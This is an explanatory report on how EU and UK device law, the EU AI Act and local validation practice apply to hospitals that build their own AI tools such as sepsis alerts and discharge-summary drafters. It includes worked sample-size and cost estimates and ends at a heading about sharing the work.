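Under EU law, a hospital that builds a sepsis flag for its own wards has made a medical device, but the device is exempt from most requirements if the hospital meets a list of conditions. This in-house exemption is part of the legislation, whereas American laboratories relied on enforcement discretion, which the FDA could withdraw.

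The EU's conditions for in-house devices are in Article 5(5) of both the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which covers tests on samples from the body. A sepsis flag that reads notes and vital signs comes under the MDR, and a Ki-67 counter under the IVDR because it examines tissue. A company that sells either product needs a CE mark, which is the company's declaration that the product meets EU law. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent certifier called a notified body must first check the company's evidence. An in-house device that meets the Article 5(5) conditions needs neither the mark nor the check.

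MDCG's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023) gives national regulators' shared interpretation of these conditions. The guidance isn't binding, and each country may restrict in-house devices further.

### What counts as making a device?

As in the United States, a hospital can become a manufacturer without retraining a model. Under the guidance, manufacturing includes modifying a device to create a new one, combining products into a new device, and building a device from a product of another type. The exemption's conditions also apply when a hospital gives a research-only product a medical purpose or changes the purpose of a CE-marked device. By the same logic, a hospital makes a device when it uses a prompt to set up a general-purpose base model to detect sepsis. Saint-Luc in Brussels seems to have read the law this way when it notified the Belgian regulator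 of its untuned assistant.

The discharge summary is a closer case. Software that only helps with paperwork has no medical purpose, but software that suggests treatment does.

### One institution, on a small scale

A hospital may not transfer a device it has made for itself to another legal entity. Hospitals in different towns can share a model if they belong to one organisation with the same quality system, but two institutions in the same building can't if they are separate legal entities. National law decides whether they are separate.

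Staff may use the software remotely, but patients may not use it outside the institution. The hypothetical hospital could therefore run its sepsis flag from a server elsewhere, but it couldn't offer discharged patients a symptom checker under the exemption. It could also send another hospital a written procedure for building the model, because MDCG does not regard a shared protocol as a device.

The exemption also excludes manufacture on an "industrial scale", which neither regulation defines. Regulators look at the production volume, the commercial aspects and the manufacturing process, and expect a hospital to make no more devices than it needs. These criteria suit physical devices such as plaster casts better than software, which costs nothing to copy. Running a diagnostic test on many samples does not by itself make production industrial, so using a model to score every patient in a large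 hospital every hour probably doesn't either.

### No equivalent device on the market

The hospital must justify in writing that no equivalent CE-marked device meets its patients' specific needs, or that none does so at the appropriate level of performance. Before it starts, it should search the products available in its own country, using sources such as Eudamed, the EU's device database. The guidance gives the example of a hospital that treats children when the commercial tests are only for adults. Another example is a test for the hormone oestradiol in women taking certain breast cancer drugs. The commercial tests work for healthy women but aren't sensitive enough for these patients.

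For a fine-tuned model, language may be the easiest justification to defend. If every commercial sepsis tool works only with English notes and the hospital writes in Estonian, its patients have a need that the market doesn't meet. The guidance excludes devices made purely for economic reasons. Doctors' preference for summaries in one dense paragraph isn't enough either, unless the format affects patients' care.

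Privacy is harder to judge because it is not obviously a need of one patient group. But a product counts as available only if the hospital can obtain it under EU, national and local rules, so a hospital whose rules forbid sending records to an outside server could argue that a cloud-only product isn't available to it.

Better performance is an acceptable reason, but it is hard to prove. Suppose the hospital runs a commercial sepsis tool and its own model on the same 60 past cases, with equal numbers of false alarms. The commercial tool catches 42 cases, including four that the hospital's model misses. The model catches 48, including ten that the tool misses. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The hospital has some evidence that its model is better, but a regulator could reasonably ask for more.

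When a hospital fine-tunes a CE-marked product, the unmodified version is an obvious candidate for the equivalent device, so the hospital has to show that the version on sale wasn't good enough for its patients. A different algorithm may help to show that the two products are technically different, but it is little evidence that patients need the new one.

The hospital must also keep checking whether a company sells an equivalent product. If one appears later, the hospital was still justified in starting to make its own device, but it should begin moving to the commercial product once that product is at least as good and meets the patients' needs. A small hospital could spend a year validating a model and then have to plan its replacement. The switch may still be good for patients, since a company with thousands of cases can usually test its product better.

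For in-house diagnostics, this condition does not apply until the end of 2030.

### Quality system, documents and a public declaration

The hospital must make and use the device under an appropriate quality management system, meaning written procedures for assigning responsibilities, controlling risks and correcting faults. The system can be limited to the part of the hospital that works on the device, which helps small institutions. A laboratory making diagnostics should comply with ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, or with national rules. MDCG considers this standard insufficient by itself because it covers running a laboratory, not manufacturing devices.

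In-house devices remain subject to the general safety and performance requirements in Annex I of each regulation. The hospital needs data on both analytical and clinical performance where relevant to the device's purpose, so the European exemption still requires much that CLIA does not. Neither regulation sets a minimum sensitivity or number of test cases.

For every in-house medical device, the hospital must keep a file describing where and how it made the device, along with the device's design, performance data and intended purpose. The file should also cover how the hospital controls its suppliers, which for a fine-tuned model would include the source and version of the base model. For diagnostics, EU law requires this file only in the highest risk class, unless national law extends the requirement to lower classes. Regulators can ask for information about any in-house device, including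 errors and complaints from routine use.

Finally, the hospital must publish a declaration with its name and address, the details needed to identify the device, and a statement that the device meets the safety requirements. If the device does not fully meet a requirement, the hospital must identify that requirement and explain why. The hospital can publish the declaration on its own website. A patient can then find out that the sepsis flag exists, but a researcher counting such tools across Europe might have to search thousands of sites.

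Nobody outside the hospital has to examine the evidence before the hospital uses the device on its first patient, unless national law requires it. The European exemption has stricter written requirements than CLIA, but it relies just as heavily on the hospital's honesty and competence.

### EURAID and three prototypes

Schönfelder, Eberlein-Gonska and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for organising this work, European Responsible AI Development (EURAID), in *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation*. They developed it from four workshops with 5 to 25 participants, and consulted clinicians, engineers, insurers, trade unionists and German health ministry officials, among others.

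In EURAID's six steps, the hospital brings together everyone the system will affect, agrees on its purpose, builds it, tests it, trains the staff, and monitors it until it is retired. The most useful proposal is a named "AI-System Owner" who is accountable for performance and safety and leads the team throughout. For a sepsis flag, this person's role would be something like that of the director every clinical laboratory has.

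The paper illustrates the framework with three tools from SmartHospital.NRW, a research project funded by the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia:

- A language model drafts discharge summaries from the hospital's information systems. The developers checked the prototype against real clinical data.
- A voice assistant at the bedside helps patients with medication schedules, diaries and translation. It runs on the premises and does not give direct medical advice.
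- A risk tool combines nursing assessments with a language model's reading of progress notes to identify patients at risk of falls, pressure ulcers or malnutrition.

All three stayed at the development stage because the project excluded clinical testing. Schönfelder and colleagues suggest follow-up trials, such as randomly assigning whole wards to use the discharge tool or not, and measuring writing time and quality. So far, the examples show that German hospitals can build these tools with many groups involved, but not that the tools help patients or that EURAID makes them safer.

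The framework lists ten roles besides the notified body, from the management board to data scientists and regulatory specialists. One person may hold several, so in a hospital with 150 beds, the person who built the model might also judge whether it is safe. The framework's designers think combining roles could speed up decisions in a small hospital, but they concede that it can leave gaps in expertise.

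### When does the AI Act make a hospital a provider?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 adds a second set of duties. Most of them fall on the "provider", the person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Starting to use a system in-house counts as putting it into service. A hospital that builds a tool to flag sepsis on an open-weight model is therefore the provider of that system from the start, even if it never sells it.

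If the hospital buys a finished system, the vendor is normally the provider. Under Article 25, the hospital becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Retraining a commercial sepsis product on local records would probably be a substantial modification, unless the vendor's original assessment had allowed for it.

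How much this matters depends on whether the system is high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, govern their training data, keep technical documentation and design for human oversight, among other duties. Schönfelder and colleagues list AI medical devices in class IIa and above as high-risk. Devices in these classes normally need assessment by a notified body, and Article 6 of the AI Act makes a medical device high-risk only if device law requires such third-party assessment.

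An in-house device doesn't need that assessment, so under the wording of Article 6 it appears not to be high-risk by this route, even if the same software would be high-risk when sold by a company. This is odd, since a missed case of sepsis is equally dangerous in both situations, but it follows from defining the high-risk category by whether a device needs a particular assessment. A hospital that gives its sepsis flag to a separate legal entity would lose the in-house exemption. The flag would then need a CE mark and almost certainly an assessment by a notified body, which would also make it high-risk under the AI Act.

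A model can also count as high-risk under Annex III of the Act, which lists uses that qualify regardless of device certification, including emergency healthcare patient triage. A model that ranks people arriving in the emergency department could be covered, but an alarm for patients already on the wards probably would not be.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The device regulations apply in the meantime, so a hospital must still meet the in-house conditions.

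### The one-third threshold

The AI Act also places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as the base model under a hospital's system. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. A modifier who becomes a provider has these duties only for the modification.

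A common estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens processed in training. Suppose the original developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and a hospital fine-tunes it on 50 million. The model's size is the same in both runs, so *N* cancels out:

50 million ÷ 15 trillion = 1 ÷ 300,000, or about 0.0003%

The hospital would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, 100,000 times as many, to reach one third. If it goes through its data three times, it should count 150 million tokens, which is still one part in 100,000. LoRA needs somewhat less computation per token than full fine-tuning, so the true share would be even lower.

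If a hospital can't find out or estimate how much compute the developer used, the guidelines substitute one third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or about 3.3 × 10²². Fine-tuning all the parameters of a 26-billion-parameter model on 50 million tokens takes about 7.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 4,300 times less.

No ordinary hospital project will come near either figure. Severance's partners trained on 90 gigabytes of medical text, perhaps 20 to 30 billion tokens, which is at most about 0.2% of 15 trillion. The threshold sensibly spares small users the paperwork of a model developer, but it is a poor guide to clinical risk because it measures the amount of training, not how the model's answers changed. It also does not change the hospital's role as provider of the *system* it builds around the model.

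### The proposed revision of the device regulations

The EU may soon loosen its conditions for in-house devices. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a broad simplification of both device regulations. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would drop the "no equivalent device" condition for diagnostics but not for other medical devices. A pathology department could then build a Ki-67 counter even if a good commercial one existed, but a hospital building a sepsis flag would still have to meet that condition.

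The proposal would also let a hospital transfer an in-house device to another health institution. According to LabMed's comparison of the texts, the transfer would have to be justified on grounds of public health, patient safety or patient health, or by a public health emergency. Both institutions would have to keep the device traceable, and the recipient would report incidents to the hospital that made it. The law firm Gleiss Lutz adds in its summary, *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, that hospitals would have fewer duties to inform regulators.

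A third change would move the device regulations from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. Most of the Act's high-risk requirements would then no longer apply directly to medical devices, and the EU would write any AI requirements into device law instead. Several governments support a single set of rules, according to the Council of the European Union's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). Some want stronger powers to set AI requirements for devices.

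TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members earn money from those checks, but the BioMed Alliance, which represents medical societies, also fears lower safety standards and weaker clinical evidence.

None of this is law yet. In June the Council, where national governments negotiate, still had not agreed on its position. The European Parliament's health committee published a draft report on 1 July (MedTech Europe, 2026) and has now adopted its position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) gives December as the date of a parliamentary vote, while the Council's report gave early 2027 as Parliament's target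 for voting on its position. Parliament and the Council must then agree on one text, so a hospital starting a project now should plan around the current conditions.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has two regimes because the EU device regulations apply in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement on trade there. A UK government memorandum confirms that the proposed amendments to those regulations would apply in Northern Ireland too.

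Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which implemented older EU directives. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has long held that a hospital does not place a device on the market if it makes the device for its own patients and keeps it within the same legal entity. The hospital then needs no CE mark or British equivalent, and does not have to show that the market lacks a similar product. NHS trusts, which run most hospitals in England, are separate legal entities, so a trust that passed its model to a neighbouring trust would lose this protection. In 2021, the MHRA consulted on attaching conditions closer to the European ones to in-house manufacture.

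Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but England's health service sets safety standards for clinical software. DCB0129 covers organisations that make the software and DCB0160 covers those that use it, so a hospital that builds its own must meet both. The hospital must keep a hazard log, write a safety case explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable, and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in risk management.

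## What does local validation take, and can a small hospital afford it?

EU device law and England's software standards both require a hospital to show that its own software is safe, but neither sets the number of patients it must test the software on. The hypothetical 150-bed hospital can probably afford to check its discharge summaries properly. The sepsis flag is harder to check because a small hospital is limited more by its number of sepsis cases than by its budget.

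### What happened with Epic's sepsis model

The best-known case for local testing involves a commercial sepsis model that Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems, had provided to hundreds of hospitals. In a 2021 *JAMA Internal Medicine* study, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. The model missed two thirds of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

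Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Michigan measured 0.63. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

Epic disputed the findings. But in 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that the company had overhauled the model, partly to make it rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. Epic also began advising hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. This gives each hospital a slightly different model, so one hospital's test results are less useful to others.

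Michigan had thousands of cases, but a small hospital could have detected a failure this large with far fewer. If it sees 60 patients with sepsis in a year and the model catches only 20 of them, the model's true sensitivity is very unlikely to be above 50%. Small samples are much better for detecting a bad model than for confirming that a model is good.

### From past records to live patients

Local validation usually starts with a test on past records that the hospital kept out of training. In *From scanner to scalpel*, Saini, Jassar and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for medical imaging and neurosurgery that divides past records into three sets. Developers train the model on the first, adjust it on the second and keep the third unused until the final test. They set the pass mark before adjusting the model so that they can't lower it after a disappointing result.

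The hospital should put all of a patient's stays in either the training set or the test set. If two of a patient's three admissions are used for training, the model may do well on the third because it was trained on that patient's history. The test set should preferably contain the most recent records rather than a random selection, since the model will be used on future patients. For the sepsis flag, the hospital should count a case as caught only if the model flagged it before a doctor ordered antibiotics.

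The next stage is silent running, in which the model reads live records but nobody on the wards sees its output. Northwestern did this with its alarm for collapsed lungs. Silent running exposes faults that don't show up in tidy old records, such as blood results that reach the model three hours late.

A small hospital can't learn much about a model's sensitivity from three months of silent running. Suppose the sepsis flag covers only the medical wards, which admit 1,200 patients a year, and 5% of them, or 60, develop sepsis. Three months would include about 15 cases. If the model caught 13 or 14 of them, its true sensitivity could still be anywhere from roughly 60% to nearly 100%.

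In supervised use, staff on one or two wards see the model's output while someone records what they do with it. An accurate model can still fail at this stage. *Working out AI validation and implementation* (Albert, 2025) reports that doctors at Emory University have largely ignored a model that alerts them to bleeding inside the skull. Many of its alerts concerned inpatients who had just had surgery, in whom some blood was expected.

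Monitoring then continues for as long as the hospital uses the model. A University of Pennsylvania model prompted cancer doctors to discuss end-of-life wishes with patients who were likely to die. According to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*, the model became 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the pandemic, and it failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation before a routine check revealed the decline.

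A small hospital would struggle to notice a similar decline in its sepsis flag. Suppose the flag's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, and the hospital investigates whenever the model misses four or more of the 15 cases in a quarter. The hospital would have only a 35% chance of noticing the decline in any one quarter. It would also investigate about once every 18 quarters even if sensitivity stayed at 90%. Waiting for missed cases is too slow, so the hospital should also track things it can count every day, such as the number of flags and the share of patients with no creatinine result. A sudden change in either is a good reason to investigate, though neither shows whether the flags are right.

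Monitoring also gets harder once doctors act on the flags. If a flag leads to early antibiotics and the patient never becomes seriously ill, the flag may look like a false alarm in the record.

### How many sepsis cases does the hospital need?

To estimate a sensitivity *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

patients who really had sepsis. If it expects a sensitivity of 90% and wants a margin of 5 percentage points, the sum is

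3.84 × 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 0.05² = 138.3

or 139 cases after rounding up. If 5% of patients develop sepsis, the hospital has to go through about 2,780 admissions to find them.

| Sepsis cases | Margin around 90% | Admissions needed | Time at 1,200 admissions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10.7 points | 600 | 6 months |
| 60 | 7.6 points | 1,200 | 1 year |
| 139 | 5 points | 2,780 | 2 years and 4 months |
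| 554 | 2.5 points | 11,080 | 9 years and 3 months |

Halving the margin requires four times as many cases. The figure of 139 also depends on the guess that sensitivity is 90%. If the true sensitivity is closer to 80%, the same margin requires 246 cases.

The hospital can test on past records instead of waiting two years and four months for new cases, but it also needs past cases for training. Five years of records contain about 300 cases, so setting aside 139 for the test leaves only about 160 for training. Older records would add cases, but from a time when doctors treated sepsis differently and perhaps used another record system. A hospital of this size may have no good way to divide its records, which is a reason to consider not retraining the model for sepsis at all.

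Even 139 cases would include only about 14 patients who speak little English, if a tenth of the hospital's patients do.

The same 2,780 admissions include 2,641 patients without sepsis, enough to estimate the false alarm rate to within about 1 percentage point. Testing on only 139 patients with sepsis and 139 without would save work and still give a fair estimate of sensitivity, but it would greatly overstate the share of alerts that are correct. If the model catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients, 90% of its alerts will be correct in this balanced test, compared with 32% on the wards, where only 5% of patients have sepsis.

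*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) gives a more extreme example, a model that detects blood samples taken from the wrong patient. Such mix-ups are rare, and in a simulation with a realistic rate of them, between 1% and 67% of the model's alerts were correct, depending on the threshold.

Other questions can be answered with fewer patients. In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) audited two models at Stanford that predict a patient's risk of dying. They checked whether the number of predicted deaths matched the number the patients' doctors expected, and they accepted a fairly wide margin, from 26% too few to 34% too many. They needed 176 patients where about a fifth were at high risk, but only 19 on a cancer ward where 70% were. By the same formula, the sepsis flag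 would need about 840 patients, including 42 with sepsis. The invented hospital could manage that within a year and would learn whether the model's risk scores are roughly right on average, but not how many patients with sepsis the flag misses.

### Reviewing 300 summaries

The hospital has no shortage of discharge summaries, so the limit here is the time it takes to read them. Suppose physicians compare 300 generated summaries with the patients' records and find no serious error. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean summaries in a row would be

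0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

or about 5%. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three: after *n* clean results, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ *n*. With 50 clean summaries, the limit would be nearly 6%.

Even a limit of 1% would still allow up to 60 seriously wrong drafts a year in a hospital that discharges 6,000 patients, and the signing physicians would have to catch them. If the reviewers find one serious error among the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

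The hospital has to define what counts as a serious error before the review starts. Nigam Shah, Stanford's chief data scientist, told Scientific American that language models summarising patients' histories had a 35% error rate even in the best case. Those models are now old, and it's hard to tell from the figure how many of the errors could have hurt anyone. A wrong dose of a blood thinner is serious, but physicians may reasonably disagree about whether a missing follow-up appointment is.

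*A prebill control plane for record integrity* suggests a more detailed measure. A reviewer marks each factual statement in a sample of finished notes as supported by the record, unsupported or impossible to judge. The unsupported rate is the number of unsupported statements divided by the number the reviewer could judge. Omissions still need a separate count.

In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of 7 minutes and 8 seconds to read and absorb a simulated primary care record. At that pace, 300 records take

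300 × 7.13 minutes = 2,140 minutes

or about 36 hours. This is the time for one reviewer, and it leaves out checking the summary itself. Two independent reviewers would need 71 hours. The slowest reading in the study took 20 minutes, which may be closer to the time a complicated hospital stay requires. At 20 minutes each, one reviewer needs 100 hours.

Another language model could do some of the reading. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* compared models with human evaluators in scoring 200 patient summaries, 40 of which were used for the final test. Forty summaries are too few to show that an automatic reviewer reliably catches rare, serious errors. A hospital could sensibly use such a reviewer to choose which drafts physicians read first, as long as physicians also read a random sample of the drafts it passed.

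### Does the College of American Pathologists require 60 slides?

Laboratories that want a ready-made sample size sometimes use 60 slides. Guidance from the College of American Pathologists (CAP) doesn't support the claim that CAP requires validation of an algorithm on at least 60 digital slides, which Khoury and Sultan make in a paper supporting in-house AI for pathology.

The number comes from a guideline that the College of American Pathologists (CAP) published in 2013 for whole slide imaging, the scanners and screens that pathologists use in place of a microscope. CAP's 2019 teaching case, *How to validate AI algorithms in anatomic pathology*, suggests borrowing the guideline's principles for AI because nothing specific to algorithms existed. It also states that neither CAP nor CLIA sets a number of specimens or an acceptable error rate. The laboratory's medical director decides both,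 as with any in-house test. The fictional laboratory in the case uses 200 cervical biopsies, and its director requires 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity, the share of healthy samples that the software correctly clears.

Sixty slides can be enough to validate a scanner by showing that pathologists reach the same diagnosis on a screen as through a microscope, but they are too few to validate an algorithm that looks for cancer. If 30 of the 60 slides contain cancer and the algorithm finds all 30, it could still miss nearly 10% of cancers. According to The Pathologist, the Digital Pathology Association recommends validating scanners and algorithms separately.

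The University of Texas Medical Branch did much more before it started using a commercial tool for prostate cancer. As Albert describes, a pathologist re-examined 318 archived slides, 104 of them with cancer. The software rated every cancer as high or medium probability. By the rule of three, it could still miss up to 3% of cancers, but pathologists there read every slide.

CAP's AI committee was preparing a guide at the end of 2025 and planned to submit it to a journal in 2026. In the meantime, committee member Nicholas Spies advised laboratories to validate AI at least as rigorously as a typical laboratory test, but said this may not be enough to reveal bias or changes in the patient population.

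### How many hospitals build and test their own models?

The newest national figures come from a 2025 survey of 2,203 American hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 69% used predictive AI and 77% used generative AI. About a third used AI to generate discharge summaries for patients, and two thirds of those hospitals got the tool only from their record system's supplier.

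Among hospitals with predictive AI, 55% used at least some models they had developed themselves, compared with 29% among hospitals with generative AI. The share that retrain models is almost certainly lower, since Richwine and colleagues think "self-developed" mostly means changes to a commercial model, such as new prompts. No national survey seems to count fine-tuned models.

Hospitals that belong to a group or have high profit margins are more likely to develop their own AI models. After adjusting for size and other characteristics, hospitals in a group were 43 percentage points more likely than independent ones to develop their own predictive models, and 23 points more likely to develop generative ones. Hospitals with profit margins in the top fifth were 15 points more likely to develop predictive models and 9 points more likely to develop generative ones.

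The 2025 results don't cover testing, so the latest national figures on it are from the 2024 survey, which ONC, the federal health technology office, analysed. Of hospitals that used predictive AI, 82% had checked the accuracy of at least some models on their own data, and another 15% didn't know whether they had. The table splits the results by type of hospital and appears to count only hospitals that tested most or all of their models.

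| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a group | 76% | 62% | 62% |

Size matters less than one might expect. Many hospitals in the same size band as the invented 150-bed hospital test their models, but fewer than half of independent hospitals do. A group can pay one team to test models for all of its hospitals, which probably explains much of the gap between independent hospitals and those in groups.

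Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) analyzed the same survey differently in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. About 47% of hospitals with predictive models checked most or all of them for accuracy and bias and also monitored them, while 33% did none of these things for most of their models. Hospitals that did all three were less likely to be using generative AI already than those that did only one or two, possibly because more careful hospitals were waiting to adopt it.

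The survey relies on hospitals' own reports, and a hospital that tested a model on 20 patients could answer yes. In Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024), Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, said he didn't know of any American health system capable of the validation that AI needs. His standard was much higher than the survey's, and neither source shows how many hospitals test their models well.

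The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) lists reasons why hospitals may skip thorough testing, including cost, a lack of technical skill, underestimating the possible harm and a belief that testing isn't required. The article is more encouraging about hospitals like the invented one, because those that had developed their own predictive models were more likely to test locally.

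### What does it cost?

The most useful published figure comes from the Stanford audit, which took 115 hours over 8 to 10 months for two models. To reduce the hours, Lu and colleagues asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a year or two, instead of waiting to see who died. They offered the doctors chocolates. Such answers are less reliable than records of actual deaths. In earlier studies, they identified between 12% and 93% of the patients who died within a year.

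The audit still gave the hospital useful results. Among general hospital patients, Epic's model identified 20% of those whose death wouldn't have surprised their doctors, and Stanford's own model identified 69%. This was partly because Stanford's model flagged 38% of patients, while Epic's flagged only 11%. Both models were less sensitive for Hispanic men whose records listed their race as "other". Poor data on patients' backgrounds was one of the main obstacles to routine audits.

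A rough budget for the invented hospital might start with those 115 hours for planning, data and analysis. Two physicians reviewing 300 summaries would add 71 hours. To check the sepsis flag, they might also read the charts of 400 patients who had blood cultures and antibiotics, and decide which of them had sepsis. At the same reading speed, that would add 95 hours. The total is about 280 hours, or 450 if hospital charts take twice as long to read as simulated ones.

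*Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* values a radiologist's time at about $284 an hour. At that rate, which is high for this work, 280 hours would cost about $80,000 and 450 hours about $128,000. These figures leave out the engineer who connects the model to live records for silent running, but they are still lower than the price of some of the servers that hospitals buy to run these models.

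Permanent staff are the larger expense. TechTarget's *The cost of AI in healthcare explained* estimates that even a small AI team could cost $500,000 a year in salaries. This is weak evidence because it relies on figures from job sites, but a director, a project manager and a data scientist would clearly cost more than one validation. In a 2025 survey of hospital finance chiefs, only half said they had enough resources to implement AI tools, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*.

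There is little research on the continuing costs. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* found few formal economic evaluations of healthcare AI, and notes that the usual methods often omit retraining and monitoring. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* concludes that there is stronger evidence that work continues after launch than there is for what that work costs. In one controlled German study, staff had no significant increase in review work. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that monitoring will use up all the time the model saves, but it also shouldn't assume that there will be a net saving.

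The invented hospital can afford to validate its summaries once, and probably every year. It can also pay for the work on the sepsis flag, but it can't get more cases by spending more. If it can't find the 139 cases it needs for the test, it should either accept a wider margin of error and say so, or buy a tool already tested elsewhere on thousands of patients and check that it isn't failing locally.

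### When should the hospital test again?

Under CLIA, any change that could affect a test's performance is a reason to establish that performance again. The same principle suits AI, although some changes need much less work than others. In CAP's teaching case, changing the algorithm requires revalidation, but adding memory to the computer, updating its operating system or moving it to another room does not. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* extends local review to prompts, templates, thresholds and where the output appears in the workflow. Saini and colleagues propose returning each major update to the appropriate earlier stage.

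For the invented hospital, that might mean the following.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New alert threshold | Recalculate missed cases and false alarms from stored scores, then supervise use |
| New prompt or template | Review a fresh sample of summaries |
| Retraining on newer records | Test on locked cases that the new version has not seen, then run silently |
| New base model | Start again from the test on past records |
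| New record system or laboratory | Run silently on the new data before switching the output back on |
| New ward or patient group | Test on that group's past records, then supervise use |

A new record system is easy to overlook because the model stays the same. Matthew Hanna, who chairs CAP's AI committee, told Albert that a change in data format can shift a model's results dramatically. He expects staff to notice, because nearly every case will look wrong. That is true of a tool that highlights cancer on a slide, but a sepsis flag that no longer receives blood results may stop sending alerts without anyone noticing.

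Frequent retraining makes validation harder. If the hospital tests five versions on the same 139 cases and keeps the best, that version's score will be partly luck. Testing each version on fresh cases would avoid this, but the medical wards produce only 60 a year. Even if the hospital accepts the wider margin of error that 60 cases give, it can properly test only one new sepsis model a year. A team that retrains every month because retraining costs little is changing the model far faster than it can find out whether the changes help.

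The hospital should also keep the previous version of the model. An open-weight model's parameters are a file, so the hospital can restore the previous version in minutes if it has decided beforehand what would trigger the change.

Makers of commercial products can commit to such rules in a predetermined change control plan, which they submit to the FDA with the device. The plan must describe the specific changes they intend to make, the data and tests they will use to make each one safely, and the benefits and risks. Any change outside the plan may need a new application.

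Suppose a company sells a sepsis model and plans to retrain it every year. Its plan might allow a release only if sensitivity stays above 88% on a new set of cases and doesn't fall by more than 3 points in any major patient group. If a version fails, customers keep the old one. The plan wouldn't cover switching to a different kind of model or extending its use from adults to newborns.

The FDA's guidance also lets a plan cover updates that differ from site to site. A company could therefore offer a model that it retrains on each hospital's records, within limits that the FDA has accepted. If a vendor offers this, it may be a better way for a small hospital to get a locally tuned sepsis flag than building one. A hospital with its own uncleared model can't rely on such a plan for legal protection, but it can still write one. Setting the pass mark before seeing the new version's results is useful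 even when no regulator requires it.

### Who does the monitoring?

In ONC's figures for 2024, 74% of hospitals with predictive AI reported that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. Two thirds had a dedicated committee.

*Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* suggests that when people share accountability for monitoring, it can go undone. Kellie Owens and two colleagues at New York University interviewed 21 people who work on medical AI, including clinicians, computer scientists and lawyers. Nearly all knew that models get worse over time, and many could describe a failure, but it had usually been discovered by chance. One had worked at an institution whose laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

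Each group had a reason to leave the oversight of a model in use to another. A computer scientist thought that machine learning researchers weren't the right people for it and that IT departments were too overwhelmed by old software. Clinicians see too few similar patients to spot a pattern. One nurse may notice that a tool failed a middle-aged Muslim woman, and a colleague may notice the same failure months later, but nobody connects the two. A legal expert said that relying on the physician to catch every error was like taking everyone except the goalkeeper off a football pitch.

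Staff turnover makes this worse. One informaticist described training junior engineers who then leave for better-paid jobs. The invented hospital may have only one person who understands its model, and it could lose that knowledge if that person resigns.

Owens and colleagues argue that hospitals may also benefit from not knowing, since they are harder to blame for a failure they never measured. The people interviewed knew about the general risk but prioritized other things, which doesn't show that hospitals deliberately avoid the information. The sample was small, and everyone in it did some academic research. Community hospitals with no researchers may well do less monitoring.

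One participant proposed copying the laboratory director role from CLIA. This would suit a small hospital because one accountable person costs less than a committee and makes it clear who is responsible. The director would need protected time, authority to switch off the model and a deputy who knows how it works. User feedback can't replace the director, since even at Saint-Luc few users rated the answers they got.

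### Could hospitals share the work?

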